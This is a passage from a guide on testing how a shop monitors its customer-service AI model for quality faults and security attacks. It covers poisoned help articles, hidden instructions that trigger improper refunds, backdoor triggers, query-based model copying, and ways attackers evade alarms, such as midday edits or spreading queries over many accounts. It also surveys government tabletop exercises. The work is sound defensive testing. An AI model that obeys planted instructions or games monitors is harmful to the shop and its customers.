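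The organiser should plant each problem alone and then all three in the same week. Some weeks should contain nothing unusual, and others a simulated holiday sale. Otherwise, staff will learn that every alarm in the test copy comes from a planted problem.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what the shop needs to know:

- The share detected is the number of planted problems that raised an alarm, divided by the number planted. Staff should calculate it separately for each threat.
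- Time to detection runs from the moment the organiser plants the problem to the first alarm about it.
- Time to correct diagnosis runs from that alarm until staff name the cause that the organiser wrote down. "Something is wrong with the kettle answers" doesn't count.
- False alarms a week come from the replayed traffic with nothing planted in it.
- Cost and added delay per request include staff time, and the delay includes only checks that finish before the customer receives the reply.

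When staff calculate the typical detection time, they must include the problems they never detected. If they detect five of 20 poisoned documents within a day and miss the other 15, the median detection time is longer than the trial, not under a day.

The number of trials limits what the results can show. Staff who name the right cause only 47% of the time still have a 5% chance of being right four times out of four. Staff who are right 86% of the time have the same chance of getting 20 out of 20. Software can easily run 20 trials of each problem to measure detection, while staff investigate only a few of the resulting alarms.

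### A completed results table

All the figures in this table are invented. The shop ran 20 two-week trials of each problem at high speed, and staff investigated up to four of the detected cases, with two working days for each.

| Planted problem | Detected | Median time to detection | Right cause named | Median time to correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated returns article | 18 of 20 | 3 days | 4 of 4 | 2 hours |
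| Poisoned article, edited at night | 19 of 20 | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 5 hours |
| Poisoned article, edited at midday, on a subject without reference prompts | 5 of 20 | Over 14 days | 1 of 4 | Over 2 days |
| 5,000 questions from one account | 20 of 20 | 2 hours | 4 of 4 | 1 hour |
| 5,000 questions from 500 accounts | 3 of 20 | Over 14 days | 1 of 3 | Over 2 days |
| Outdated article, night edit and one bulk account together | All three in 17 of 20 | 3 days for the last of the three | All three in 1 of 4 | Over 2 days |

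Ordinary traffic produced 12 false alarms a week. At 20 minutes each, they took four hours of staff time, costing the shop £120, or 1.2p for each of its 10,000 weekly replies. Software and model calls added 0.45p per reply. The checks usually delayed a reply by 30 milliseconds, but by at least 400 milliseconds for the slowest 5%.

The monitoring detected 65 of the 100 problems planted alone. That overall rate means little because it depends on the mix of trials. If the shop had run the 500-account trials with one account instead, and detected all of those problems too, the total would have been 82 with the same monitoring. The separate rows are more useful because they show that the shop should write reference prompts for the uncovered subjects and group accounts that share payment details or wording.

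When all three problems occurred together, staff usually blamed the outdated article on the intruder, because the article's alarm went off while they were investigating the night edit. Linking alarms can cause this mistake as well as prevent others. Staff could avoid it by restoring one document at a time and checking which failures stop.

The detection figures also can't show whether combining the two kinds of monitoring helped. Suppose quality alarms caught 32 of the 100 single problems and security alarms caught 41, including 8 that the quality alarms also caught. Two teams that never spoke to each other would together have detected the same 65. To test the combination, the organiser should give some investigators the linked records and others only their own team's records, then compare how often and how quickly each group identifies the right cause. The groups need different people because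 anyone who has already solved a case knows the answer.

### Attackers who adapt

Good results on known attacks overstate how well the monitoring protects a model, because real attackers can change their methods once they learn what raises an alarm. Published tests have generally found that detectors perform worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The invented results illustrate how an attacker may avoid detection more often by making small changes. When the attacker made the edit at midday instead of at night and chose a subject without reference prompts, detections fell from 19 trials to five. When the attacker spread the questions over 500 accounts, detections fell from 20 trials to three.

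The shop can test for this by asking a colleague or outside specialist to read the alarm rules and spend a day or two trying to get around them. The results show only what one tester managed in the time available, and the shop should report them separately from the standard trials. It should also keep some planted problems secret from whoever sets the alarm levels, who could otherwise tune the system to pass.

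### Public exercises

Several governments have held tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident instead of handling real alarms. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the US government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA reported that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an incident. CISA has since held a second exercise, and its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the lessons from both were meant for a playbook on working together during incidents.

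A French exercise in February 2025 came closer to the problem of combined monitoring. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, organised it because AI and cyber security experts weren't cooperating enough, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). It involved 200 professionals and more than 70 companies.

The script is in ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*. In one part, an attacker poisons the training data of an airport's video-surveillance model. The first sign is a quality problem. The surveillance team reports so many false positives that it struggles to keep up. The system then detects armed people who aren't there and automatically orders an evacuation. Security staff later find recordings of people holding up a strange symbol, which turns out to be the trigger for a backdoor. If a quality team had treated the false positives as drift, it might have retrained the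 model or adjusted its threshold, and nobody would have looked for an intruder at the supplier.

The organisers told participants about each event and asked how they would respond, so the exercise couldn't measure whether they would have detected the attack. Another organisation could adapt the published kit to test detection by giving the quality team only the false-positive counts and the security team only the access records, then timing how long the two teams take to compare them.

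ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants thought a drift in performance or an unexpected bias could be a sign of tampering, and that they wanted monitoring to adjust its alarm thresholds after a confirmed attack. These are experts' opinions from a discussion, not test results. The recommendations ANSSI compiled from the discussions include sharing relevant information in both directions between the people who manage AI systems and the security team.

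More recent exercises have tested government decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without clear triggers for declaring a crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The shop would have the same problem on a smaller scale if nobody had decided how many suspicious refunds justify switching off the refund tool.

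Some AI exercises are not useful models for testing combined monitoring. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), for example, describes an event about using AI to defend networks, not about defending AI systems.

None of these exercises shows how many organisations monitor AI systems for both quality and security. Rao and colleagues say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, but their workshops and literature review can't show what share of organisations do both. The shop's most useful comparison is therefore with its own earlier results.

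### When to repeat the exercise

The results apply only to the system that the shop tested. Three kinds of change should lead staff to repeat at least part of the exercise:

- After a model update, staff should repeat the trials with hidden instructions, because the new model may obey some that the old one ignored. They should also measure false alarms again, since a change in style or length can set off alarms that depend on the old baseline.
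- After adding a tool, staff should plant an instruction that tries to misuse it and check that the logs record the result. They should measure false alarms again too, because a new tool can disrupt existing detectors, as it did for Solomon and colleagues.
- After adding a data source, such as customer reviews, staff should plant a false document there. The alarms for edited help articles may not cover reviews, which strangers can write.

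The shop also needs to test the monitoring after changing it, for example after replacing its model judge or raising an alarm level. If the provider updates its model without notice, an identity test can raise an alarm, and the shop can then test the monitoring again.

Staff should also test on a schedule, because attackers and customers change even when the system doesn't. Rao and colleagues describe the right interval for monitoring as an open question. In his guide to the UK Code, Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" according to risk. High-risk systems need continuous, daily or weekly action, while quarterly or annual action is enough for lower risks. For the shop, a short automated test each month and a full exercise with staff once a year would be reasonable, but a hospital should test more often.

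### A minimum set for small deployers

Small companies can fairly object that they don't have enough staff for all this. The invented results involved 23 investigations. If each took two people half a day, the total would be 23 person-days, not counting the time to build the test copy and write the planted problems. A company with one engineer doesn't have that time, and the engineer would already know about any problem they had planted, so the test wouldn't show whether they would have noticed it otherwise.

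The reply is that four simpler measures cover part of the need:

| Measure | Minimum version | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Dated copies of documents, prompts and settings, and the model version for each reply | Finding what changed before replies got worse |
| Reference prompts | 20 questions a day on the most common and most dangerous subjects | Broad faults, and tampering on those subjects |
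| Usage limits | Caps on requests per account, tokens per reply, refunds per day and spending on each API key | Floods of requests, stolen keys and repeated refunds |
| Rollback | Weekly backups kept for a year, and a practised way to restore them | Recovering from a fault or an attack |

These measures are strongest against ordinary faults, which probably make up most of a small deployer's problems. According to Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's assistants, and victims may not notice or report attacks, so the true share of attacks could be higher.

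Usage limits reduce losses even when staff don't know the cause. If the assistant can issue only ten refunds a day of up to £50 each, an attacker can take at most £500 a day through that tool. Reaching the limit also alerts staff, though an honest customer may then have to wait for a refund.

Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For a small shop, this could be a one-page note on who may switch off the assistant, how to do it and who will answer customers in the meantime.

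The shop can test the minimum set in an afternoon. The engineer asks a colleague to change one article in a test copy, checks whether a reference prompt fails, and times how long it takes to find and restore the old version. Brennen's organisation, In-Q-Tel, runs 60-minute role-play exercises on AI failures.

But the minimum set leaves many threats uncovered:

- A hidden instruction can trigger a few improper refunds below the daily limit while the replies stay correct.
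- False information on a subject without a reference prompt can remain until a customer complains.
- Poisoned memory can affect individual customers without affecting the test account.
- A backdoor can stay hidden because no reference prompt contains its trigger.
- Someone can copy the assistant's knowledge through hundreds of accounts that each stay within their limits.
- An attacker who takes over a customer's account can read that person's orders with a handful of normal requests.

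A small shop may reasonably accept these risks for an assistant that only answers questions about kettles. The refund tool makes the risks more expensive. If the shop can't afford to have someone regularly compare refunds with customers' requests, it should require a person to approve each refund or remove the tool.
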